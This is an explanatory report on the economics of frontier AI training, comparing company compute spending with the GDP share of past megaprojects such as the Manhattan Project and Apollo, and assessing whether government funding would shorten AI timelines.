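# Government spending on frontier AI training: how large it could be and what it would change

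## What AI training costs and who pays for it now

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. Making one requires a training run, a single computation in which tens of thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. In 2026, companies pay for most of this computing. Governments have paid for very large technical projects before, including the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. Government spending on AI at that scale might bring very capable systems forward by years, or by hardly anything. The size of the effect matters for timeline forecasts (estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability), because forecasters usually assume that companies pay and that spending stops growing at some ceiling.

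Compute means computing power used for AI. Analysts measure it in operations or in chips. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor.

People use "the cost of AI" for three different amounts. One training run can cost somewhat over $100 million. A leading developer's yearly bill for compute is in the tens of billions. The whole industry's capital spending, on lasting assets such as chips, data centres and power plants, is approaching $1 trillion a year. A public programme of $10 billion would pay for such a training run many times over, cover a fifth of OpenAI's yearly compute bill at its 2026 rate, and add about 1% to the industry's yearly capital spending.

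### The price of one run

The leading developers rarely publish the cost of a final training run, meaning the computation that produces the released model, excluding earlier experiments. In the prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote that its runs may last weeks or months and cost "many millions of dollars", with no guarantee that any particular run would succeed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

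Estimating the price of a training run, such as one of 10²⁶ FLOP, requires only a chip speed, a utilisation rate and an hourly price.

For the speed, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, describe Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. In March 2025 it held 200,000 chips of the H100 generation with a combined peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so each chip could manage about 10¹⁵. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, and 40% of peak is a reasonable assumption for what they achieve. Then:

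10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.

The hourly price of a chip has to be estimated indirectly. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million during 2025. Press reports put the company's cloud bill that year at $16 billion. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 units and supplied nearly 8 billion chip-hours, at about $2 an hour. Epoch AI also reports that prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would raise this estimate to perhaps $2.60.

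So a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million at the 2025 price and $180 million at the 2026 price. If utilisation fell from 40% to 30%, the cost would rise by a third. A buyer that buys less compute than OpenAI might also pay more per hour. But none of this changes the order of magnitude, and even a run ten times larger would cost less than $2 billion at 40% utilisation.

Colossus would need about two weeks for the job. Pilz and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost about $7 billion, so the rent for the run is only 2% or 3% of that. A government that wanted to train one model could rent chips if it found a willing owner with enough of them in one place, but it would have to buy the hardware if it wanted its own capacity.

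### A developer's yearly bill

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the company expects to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). It spent about $30 million in 2017. At $180 million each, $50 billion would pay for nearly 280 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than the number of models OpenAI releases.

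Part of the difference comes from research. R&D compute covers both experiments and training, and the experiments use more of it than the final training runs do. Researchers test data mixtures, model designs and training methods on smaller models before committing a large cluster for weeks, and they discard most of what they try. Some of the large runs also fail. The rest of the difference comes from serving users, because every answer takes further computation after the model is trained. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving its roughly one billion users. In 2024 the R&D share was higher, and most of that R&D compute went to research and experiments.

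Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet estimates that free access took at most $640 million more, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. That would buy more than 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months, though it overstates research spending somewhat because it includes Anthropic staff using Claude for their daily work. Anthropic might have spent more on serving customers if it had had more chips, since it told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute.

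Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a yearly rate of close to $40 billion. Epoch AI puts the growth in spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $19 billion for that period.

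The much larger figures in circulation cover many years. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases by November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest stretches to 2045. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors a long-term compute target of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July. The $50 billion and $70.7 billion figures are the appropriate ones to compare with a government's annual budget.

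### Capital spending across the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, mostly from hyperscalers, the large cloud companies that buy the chips and put up the buildings. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so at that price it was renting roughly $70 billion of other companies' assets. Its rent repays those companies over several years, so adding the developers' bills to the industry's capital spending would count the same chips twice.

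In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. That is almost 1% of world output, or the equivalent of 3% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The comparison with US GDP is useful because historians usually express the size of megaprojects this way. But because the spending is worldwide, the figure does not show that the United States is devoting 3% of its own output to AI.

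Later figures point to the same range. According to a Barron's analysis in Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026), the five largest spenders (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026, and analysts expected another $469 billion in the second half and over $1 trillion in 2027. Analysts' forecasts have so far been far too low. Their forecasts for fiscal 2027 had risen by an average of 183% since they first made them, compared with a normal revision of 33% over the past decade. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the same five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in the most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. The latest figure is equivalent to about $920 billion a year. It includes some assets unrelated to AI and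 leaves out every other company, so it matches the Epoch AI estimate only loosely.

### Where the money comes from

Customers now pay for a large part of Anthropic's compute. The company had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express. OpenAI relied much more on investors in 2025, when it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which cites figures in the Financial Times.

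Amazon and Google, which hold stakes in Anthropic, also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic also turned to the stock market. Observer reported that shortly before the sale, Anthropic expected to raise $84.6 billion after fees from the public offering and a private placement with partners that included Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

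How much a government could add depends partly on how easily companies can raise money themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers plan infrastructure that costs far more than their profits, and possibly more than they can raise on their own, but Anthropic's case suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. If that is right, companies can already pay for about as many chips as they can get, and public money would buy few extra ones. There are signs of strain, though. The five large spenders' capital outlays exceeded their operating cash flow by $31.8 billion in their latest quarter, and in a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months. Public money would add more after companies cut back than it would in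 the conditions of late 2026.

### Who uses the chips and who owns them

The frontier developers set off the boom in AI chips, yet they probably use less than half of them. To reach this estimate, Epoch AI had to piece together evidence of uneven quality. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which converts into H100-equivalents once one assumes a mix of chips. For Anthropic there is an internal OpenAI memo and the reported size of its cloud bill. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute between them, but they also use it for advertising, for recommending content and, in Google's case, for renting to outside customers, and the share that reaches their frontier laboratories is largely a guess. In September Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025:

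| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but not all of them were installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share was about half. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the running chips.

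The remainder gives the leaders room to grow faster than the industry. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI considers a case in which the top two developers start with 20% of world compute and keep up that pace. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and to sustain fourfold growth, capital spending would have to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI itself starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Government money might make the most difference around then, toward 2030, when private developers can no longer grow faster than chip production,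 although the government would be trying to buy chips from the same factories.

Governments own a small and shrinking share of AI supercomputing capacity. Pilz and colleagues assembled data on about 500 AI supercomputers, which they define as single-campus systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20%. At the start of 2019, the leading system was the US government's Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025, Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's performance. The performance of the best company systems multiplied by 2.7 each year and that of the best public systems by 1.9, so over six years company systems grew about eight times as much.

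These data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and stop in March 2025, but Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative. If anything, the true public share may be lower, because Google says little about its own chips and the dataset misses many of them. Corporate spending has also more than doubled since then. The dataset places about 75% of performance in the United States and 15% in China.

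The gap is even wider for any other state, and it is growing. The cost of reaching the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A budget that matches that cost on the day a legislature approves it would cover only about 29% to 50% of the cost a year later.

### The argument that public money would shorten timelines

The argument has five premises, and it needs all of them.

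1. A government could spend at megaproject scale. This is a claim about means: whether a modern state could find, for several years running, a share of GDP like the one that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took.
2. It would do so for AI. Having the means is not enough. Some event or rivalry would have to persuade a legislature to pay for a national project, a state-initiated programme that funds or gathers AI compute on that scale, when companies are already paying for the technology.
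3. The money would quickly buy much more compute. Chips, memory and electricity all take time to supply, and a large order placed in a tight market can raise prices before it raises output.
4. That compute would be additional, meaning that nobody would have built it otherwise. With private capital spending near $1 trillion a year, a public buyer could easily end up with chips that a hyperscaler would have bought.
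5. More compute would bring capabilities forward. It does so only to the extent that compute is what limits progress, as opposed to research ideas, data or the time that experiments take.

Even if each premise holds in part, the shortfalls multiply. Suppose a government commits $200 billion to AI data centres, but only half of it has become working machines by the date that matters, and half of those machines displace private ones. The net gain is $50 billion worth of data centres. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that is about 1.3 gigawatts, less than OpenAI alone was renting at the end of 2025.

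## What past megaprojects cost as a share of the economy

The argument's first premise is that a government could spend on AI at the scale of a megaproject. The United States has spent at that scale before, on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Analysts usually compare the two by GDP share, which is a project's spending in one year divided by the country's GDP that year. Published shares run from 0.4% to about 1%. In an economy of about $32 trillion, roughly the size of US GDP in 2026, that range is about $130 billion to $320 billion a year. The published shares differ mostly because analysts divide different sums by different years' GDP.

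### The Manhattan Project

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946. It built a design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico and factories for bomb fuel at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. In a Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, Stine (2009) puts the total cost at $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time, an average of $440 million a year over five fiscal years. In its peak year, the project accounted for 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of federal spending.

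Planners had expected the Manhattan Project to cost far less. Stine cites an original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), Vannevar Bush, a senior scientific administrator, told President Roosevelt in December 1942 to expect $400 million. The final cost was about five times Bush's estimate.

Stine gives 1946 as the peak year of Manhattan Project spending, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944. The earlier date looks right, because Brookings counts $1.89 billion of spending by the end of 1945, which leaves only about $300 million for 1946. Stine's percentages also fit 1944 better. Stine puts peak-year spending at 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of federal spending, which implies that federal spending was about 40% of GDP. It was that high at the height of the war but had fallen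 to about a quarter by 1946. US GDP in 1944 was roughly $225 billion, so the peak year cost about $900 million, or two-fifths of the project's total cost.

The 1% figure comes from dividing three years of Manhattan Project spending by one year of GDP. In a 2017 study, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan correctly calculated that the project's three-year cost of $2 billion was nearly 1% of GDP in 1945. Carey (2018) quoted them in a footnote to *Interpreting AI compute trends*, an analysis of how long AI developers could keep raising their spending, but wrote that the United States had spent 1% of annual GDP on the project. Carey treats the result as the peak rate of spending, which makes it about two and a half times too high. Some timeline forecasts use 1% of GDP as their spending ceiling, but the Manhattan Project doesn't support that as a yearly figure.

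Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein calculates that about 80% went on producing uranium and plutonium and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. K-25, a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, took 27%. Facilities and equipment, as opposed to operations, made up 73% of the total. An AI project would probably divide its budget in a similar way, with chips, buildings and power supply costing far more than the researchers.

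The war made the Manhattan Project much easier to pay for. According to Brookings, the project cost $20 billion up to August 1945, in 1996 dollars, compared with $64 billion for tanks and $31.5 billion for bombs, mines and grenades. Wellerstein estimates that the atomic bomb accounted for 0.7% of US spending on the war. There was also little public argument about the project. According to Stine, congressional leaders essentially gave the War Department a "blank check" in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about the work. A government that wanted to spend 0.4% of GDP on AI in peacetime would have to ask for the money openly, in competition with everything else in the budget.

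### Apollo

Apollo had to compete for money in that way. The figures below for 1960 to 1963 come from *Appendix H* of an official NASA history, and those for 1966 from Stine.

| Fiscal year | Apollo | All of NASA |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $0.1 million | $524 million |
| 1961 | $1 million | $964 million |
| 1962 | $160 million | $1.67 billion |
| 1963 | $617 million | $3.67 billion |
| 1966 (peak) | $3.0 billion | $4.5 billion |

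Apollo's budget grew about 19-fold in the four years to 1966. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a NASA history, reports that the number of contractor employees also rose, from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965.

Political support was already weakening by the time spending peaked. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history, many Americans thought their country had won the space race, and the war in Vietnam and President Johnson's social programmes were costing more than anyone had foreseen. NASA asked for $5.58 billion for fiscal 1967. The president cut the request to $5.01 billion, and Congress cut it again to $4.97 billion. The cuts barely affected Apollo itself and fell instead on its planned successor. Spending on Apollo then declined, although the first landing was still three years away. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA requested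 no money for Apollo for fiscal 1974, on the grounds that the programme had met its objectives.

US GDP was $815 billion in 1966. Apollo's $3.0 billion was 0.37% of GDP, which Stine rounds to 0.4%, and NASA's $4.5 billion was 0.55%, which Carey rounds to 0.5%. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, put NASA's peak at about 0.8%. That figure is harder to reproduce, because it implies $6.5 billion, more than NASA requested for the following year. But $4.5 billion looks too low for the whole agency, since Congress gave it nearly $5 billion for 1967 after two rounds of cuts. Part of the gap may arise because the cash an agency pays out in a year can differ from the new money it receives. NASA's total spending probably peaked at between 0.6% and 0.8% of GDP.

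Apollo alone is a better benchmark for a single national project than NASA's whole budget, which also paid for science probes, aeronautics and much else. But even Apollo's total depends on what one includes. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019), by the space policy analyst Casey Dreier, describes notes he found in NASA's archive from an undated "Apollo Cost Consensus Meeting" at which nobody was fully prepared to discuss the problem. Stine uses $19.4 billion. The Planetary Society's figure is $25.8 billion, including $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead, and adding the earlier Gemini flights and the robotic Moon probes brings it to $28 billion. If Stine's figure for the peak year is too low by the same proportion as the total, Apollo's peak was nearer 0.5% of GDP than 0.4%.

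The yearly averages were much lower than the peaks. Dreier calculated in *A new accounting for Apollo* that a programme taking the same share of the economy as Apollo would have cost $641 billion in 2019. That was about 3% of that year's GDP, or roughly 0.2% a year over Apollo's 14 fiscal years. The Manhattan Project cost about 1% of one year's GDP over five years, which is also 0.2% a year. Chessen and Martell (2025) are therefore mistaken when they write in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that both projects took about 0.4% of GDP annually. Each took that much only around its peak. The difference between peak and average spending matters for AI because chips wear out and become obsolete within a few years, so a project would have to keep buying them to stay at the frontier.

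### Converting the costs to 2026 dollars

Three common ways to convert an old cost into present money are to adjust it for inflation, keep its share of GDP the same, or keep its share of the federal budget the same. The table applies each method to the peak year, assuming US GDP of $32 trillion, federal spending of $7.4 trillion, and prices 50% higher than in 2008, the base year Stine uses. All three inputs are approximate.

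| | Original cost | By inflation | By GDP share | By share of federal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $0.9 billion | $14 billion | $130 billion | $75 billion |
| Apollo | $3.0 billion | $23 billion | $120 billion | $160 billion |
| All of NASA | $4.5 billion | $34 billion | $180 billion | $240 billion |

For the Manhattan Project, the highest figure is nine times the lowest. The inflation and GDP columns differ only because the US economy has grown. After inflation, it is about nine times as large as in 1944 and five times as large as in 1966. The budget column varies more because federal spending has also changed as a share of GDP, from about 40% in 1944 to 17% in 1966 and 23% in 2026.

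Adjusting for inflation shows what a project would cost to repeat, or what else people could have bought with the money. The result depends heavily on the price index. BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* uses consumer prices to convert the $25.8 billion spent on the whole of Apollo to $189 billion in 2025 dollars. The Planetary Society converts the same amount to $309 billion, using an index that NASA keeps for aerospace projects. The cost of rockets and the engineers who build them has risen faster than the price of groceries. Neither index suits AI, since the price of a given amount of computation has tended to fall. Berg and Ho assume that each dollar buys 30% more computation every year.

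GDP share is the better measure of how much an economy can divert to one purpose. A project takes chips, power stations and skilled workers from other uses, and a country with five times the output can spare about five times as much. It is therefore the conversion for testing whether a government has the means, but voters might not accept the same percentage again. Someone might reasonably think that a rich country should need less of its income for one large project, or that it can afford more.

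A project's share of the federal budget is a better measure of its political priority than its share of the economy, because it shows how highly the government ranked the project against its other spending. But Congress has less room in 2026 budgets than it had in the 1960s, because pensions, health programmes and interest payments now take most of the money without an annual vote. Congress decides on only about a quarter of federal spending each year, and a $130 billion project would take about 7% of that quarter. Congress could also borrow the money, as it does for much of its other spending, so the project depends more on its willingness to spend than on its ability to.

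Measured by share of GDP, the precedents suggest that the United States could spend about $130 billion in a peak year and $65 billion a year on average. A comparison with all of NASA, using Berg and Ho's 0.8%, could support a peak of up to about $250 billion. A country with a tenth of US output would get about $13 billion from the same 0.4% used for the $130 billion peak, but would pay the same price for chips.

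### What governments spent after the first bomb

The Manhattan Project was only the start of US spending on nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* puts the total at $5.8 trillion in 1996 dollars, including some future costs of dismantling weapons and cleaning up waste. The Manhattan Project accounts for less than half a percent of that. More than half went to the aircraft, missiles and submarines used to deploy the weapons. The total averages about $100 billion a year over 57 years, or around $200 billion a year in 2026 dollars.

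US spending on nuclear weapons was highest as a share of GDP early on. Carey quotes Allen and Chan as writing that nuclear weapons averaged 30% of defence spending from 1947 to 1952, and that defence spending was 15% of GDP in 1952. Carey multiplies the two to get 4.5% of GDP. That is too high for the whole period, because the United States was fighting in Korea in 1952 and had spent a much smaller share of GDP on defence in the late 1940s. But even a third of that estimate, 1.5% of GDP, would be nearly four times the Manhattan Project's peak.

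So 0.4% isn't a hard limit on what a state will spend on a technology it considers vital to its survival. But the larger sums came after the US bomb had worked and the Soviet Union had tested its own. Before that, the US government committed a few tenths of a percent to find out whether a bomb was possible. The equivalent for AI would be a state that spends moderately until a system proves militarily decisive, then spends several times more. The extra spending would come too late to speed up that system, though it might speed up later ones.

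### Longer, smaller and less successful programmes

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had a war or a rivalry behind them, and people remember them in large part because they succeeded. Estimates based on these two alone will overstate how often governments spend at this scale and how well it turns out. Some less favorable cases help correct that. The costs below are in the dollars of the time unless the table gives another year, and the GDP shares are approximate.

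| Programme | Years | Cost | Share of GDP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Highways | 1956 to early 1990s | $129 billion | 0.4% under the 1956 plan |
| US energy technology research | 1974–2008 | $118 billion (2008 dollars) | 0.1% at the peak |
| Superconducting Super Collider | 1987–1993 | $2 billion spent, over $10 billion planned | under 0.01% |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | 0.002% |
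| Fifth Generation project (Japan) | 1982–1992 | about $400 million | under 0.002% |

The Interstate Highways are the best evidence that a democracy can pay for something this large without secrecy or an emergency. In 1956 Congress authorised about $25 billion over 13 years, or 0.4% of that year's GDP annually. The work took almost three times as long as planned. *The Scale of Large Projects* (Olson 2018), a list of rough estimates adjusted for inflation, puts the network at $500 billion, Apollo at $200 billion and the Manhattan Project at $30 billion. The highway money kept coming for decades because fuel taxes went into a dedicated fund, so the programme didn't have to win general revenue every year, and because nearly every member of Congress had a road to open. A national AI project has no obvious tax to fund it, and a few very large data centres would benefit only a few districts. Each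 new stretch of highway added value before the network was finished, and half a training cluster would be useful too, but a project that takes 35 years is too slow to matter on AI timelines that most forecasters measure in years.

Federal energy research was a response to an economic threat. Stine includes it because politicians kept calling for a Manhattan Project for energy. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Carter called the energy problem the "moral equivalent of war", and the federal government eventually spent more on energy technology than it had on Apollo, by Stine's inflation-adjusted figures. But annual spending never exceeded 0.1% of GDP and fell steadily through the 1980s. As part of the effort, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large plants that industry considered too risky. It closed in 1986, after falling energy prices had removed much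 of the reason for it. Environmental problems, poor administration and a lack of support from the Reagan administration also contributed.

Stine attributes the difference mainly to goals and customers. The Manhattan Project had to build a bomb, and Apollo had to land people on the Moon and bring them back. Energy research had to make supply more diverse, commercially viable and clean, and those aims sometimes conflicted. The government was also the only customer for bombs and Moon rockets, so it could declare success when they worked. Energy technologies had to sell in a market that the government didn't control.

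In October 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator planned for an 87-kilometre circular tunnel south of Dallas, even though it had a clear goal and a government customer. Its estimated cost had risen from about $4.4 billion to more than $10 billion, and around a quarter of the tunnel had been dug. The country could easily have afforded it, since annual spending never reached 0.01% of GDP. But the Soviet Union had collapsed, new members of Congress wanted to reduce the deficit, and the project's scientific rivals were in Switzerland rather than the Soviet Union. The Manhattan Project had overrun its estimates by much more but survived because it was secret and the country was at war.

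Two programmes from the 1980s were closer to AI. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Its engineers chose logic programming on specially designed parallel machines. The machines ran, but ordinary commercial computers improved so fast that few people wanted the specialised ones, and the software found little use outside research. The US military's Strategic Computing Initiative aimed to build an autonomous land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles, all of which needed advances in machine vision, speech and reasoning. Some of the work proved useful in parallel computing and military logistics. The general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for did not appear, and the agency in charge cut much of its AI funding in the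 late 1980s.

As a share of GDP, both computing programmes were about 200 times smaller than Apollo at its peak, so they are weak evidence of what spending 0.4% of GDP would achieve. They do show the risk of a government committing to the wrong technical approach. That risk seems lower for a project that buys chips to train larger versions of models that already work. The project would still face it if the money went to an untested alternative, or if a better method made the chips obsolete.

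Comparing Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current programme to return people to the Moon, separates the effect of rivalry on spending from that of technology. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026), Dreier projects that Artemis will have spent about $105 billion from 2017 to its first landing, while Apollo spent about $290 billion to reach the same point, both in 2025 dollars. The United States is much richer now, yet it chose to spend about a third as much to reach the same destination. Part of the saving may come from starting with half a century of experience, but Dreier's explanation is that the country funded Apollo as a race it had to win and Artemis with less urgency.

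A few examples are enough to establish that a state could spend 0.4% of GDP on a megaproject, but because of selection bias, we can't tell from them how likely that is. The programmes here that reached 0.4% had a world war, a contest with the Soviet Union or a dedicated tax. The rest spent 0.1% or far less. For AI, 0.1% of GDP would be about $32 billion a year, less than OpenAI alone expects to spend on computing in 2026.

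### The dispute over the analogy

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI usually have rivalry with China in mind. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave as its top recommendation a programme of this kind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Chris Wright of the US Department of Energy has called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*. Berg and Ho take a Manhattan Project for AI to mean that the government starts the project and pools private companies' computing, and that spending reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the original or the Apollo programme. Only the last requires very large new sums, because a government could start a project and pool existing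 chips for much less.

The Manhattan Project resembles frontier AI training in several ways. Both turn scientific knowledge into an industrial system, and both need vast amounts of equipment and electricity in a few places. In both, people fear that a rival will get there first and feel pressure to build before the design is settled. At Oak Ridge, the Army paid for several methods of enriching uranium at once because it didn't know which would work, much as AI developers pay for experiments that they later discard.

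Wellerstein has argued for years that people should stop using the Manhattan Project as a general model. Secrecy shaped all of it and let officials hide cost overruns and avoid debate about changes of purpose. The project began out of fear of a German bomb and ended with attacks on Japan, which had no bomb. The secrecy also failed to keep out Soviet spies. Wellerstein would accept a new Manhattan Project only if a nation faced a comparable threat to its existence. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020) quoted Wellerstein as calling the project a "terrible analogy" for research programmes in general, while allowing that parts of it might be useful against the pandemic.

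Chessen and Martell want a large national programme modelled on Apollo. Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the research organisation RAND, and Martell was the US Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They expect AGI to be useful across many fields, as electricity is, so they think a country gains most by spreading it through the economy. They think a secret military programme would make that harder because it would lose the public's trust, and that it could provoke a race with China, which they consider especially good at building infrastructure quickly. Their programme would be civilian and open, and would pay for education, safety research, data, energy supply and technical approaches that companies neglect.

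Their case against secrecy is strong, but their proposal isn't much like Apollo. Apollo had a single goal that anyone could check, and about two-thirds of the money went on rockets and spacecraft. The education and spin-offs they praise were by-products. A programme with many civilian aims and private customers looks more like the energy research that Stine contrasts with Apollo, and it could have the same trouble with conflicting goals. The choice of model also affects timelines. If a government spent $130 billion a year on their whole plan, perhaps only a small part would go to computing for frontier training, whereas a project on the Manhattan model would put most of that sum into data centres and their power supply.

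The analogies to the Manhattan Project and Apollo both leave out private spending. There was no commercial market for atomic bombs in 1942 or flights to the Moon in 1961, so public money created nearly all of the activity. As a share of US GDP, capital spending by the five largest technology companies in 2026 is already around seven times the Manhattan Project's peak, though not all of it is for AI. A government spending 0.4% of GDP would be a large new customer in an existing market. This weakens the analogies more than differences in secrecy or goals do, at least for judging how much a project would change.

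People also disagree about whether a national project will happen at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running the main AGI effort by some time between late 2026 and 2028, because the technology would matter too much to national security to leave to start-ups. But armed forces also depend on electricity, steel, jet engines and computers, and governments mostly buy these from private industry and keep only the last few steps of weapons production secret. Nuclear weapons were unusual in that the state controlled almost the whole supply chain. If AI turns out to be an input to thousands of products, the government can keep buying it from private companies.

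Aschenbrenner's side answers that making bomb fuel was hard to copy and needed enormous plants, and that training a frontier model needs similarly conspicuous quantities of advanced chips. They add that a spy could steal a trained model, since it is a file, which gives a government a reason to take charge of security at the companies. These points seem right, and they make some form of state control more likely for AI than it was for electricity. But guarding a laboratory or restricting chip exports costs far less than buying the chips, so a government might take considerable control of AI without spending close to 0.4% of GDP.

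Berg and Ho don't predict that a project will happen, and they point out that the war or crisis most likely to prompt one, such as a conflict over Taiwan, could also cut off the supply of chips. Similar proposals in the past also give some reason for doubt. Wellerstein found in 2013 that someone called for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for purposes ranging from cancer and cybersecurity to nutritional supplements. Few of these calls reached a vote. In June 2009, a year after oil prices had reached a record, the House of Representatives considered one of them, the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, as an amendment and rejected it by 256 votes to 172.

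## What the United States government spends on AI computing

The second premise is that a government would choose to spend at megaproject scale on AI. The United States is the best place to test this because it has a record of such projects. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion to give the military its own AI computing. As a share of GDP, that is about a third of the Manhattan Project's peak. By late November Congress had provided none of it. Two smaller plans came to $9 billion for the intelligence agencies and $5 billion for science. The government also lends to AI companies and takes equity stakes in them, but that money finances the companies' own investments and doesn't buy computing for the government.

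### From request to payment

Federal spending goes through several stages, and news reports often mix up figures from different ones. The president sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force. The armed services committees write an authorisation bill, which sets policy and recommends an amount for each programme but provides no money. The appropriations committees write a separate bill that provides the money. After Congress passes an appropriation and the president signs it, the department can obligate the money by signing contracts. The Treasury then pays the contractors as they deliver. For a large construction project, these payments, called outlays, can come years after the appropriation.

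The House and Senate each write their own versions of both bills, so one programme can have half a dozen figures in the same year. For the F-35 fighter, the Congressional Research Service lists a request of $21.4 billion for fiscal 2027, while the committees' versions run from $9.25 billion to $9.68 billion. The committees' figures are so much lower because they cover only discretionary money, and $12.3 billion of the request was mandatory.

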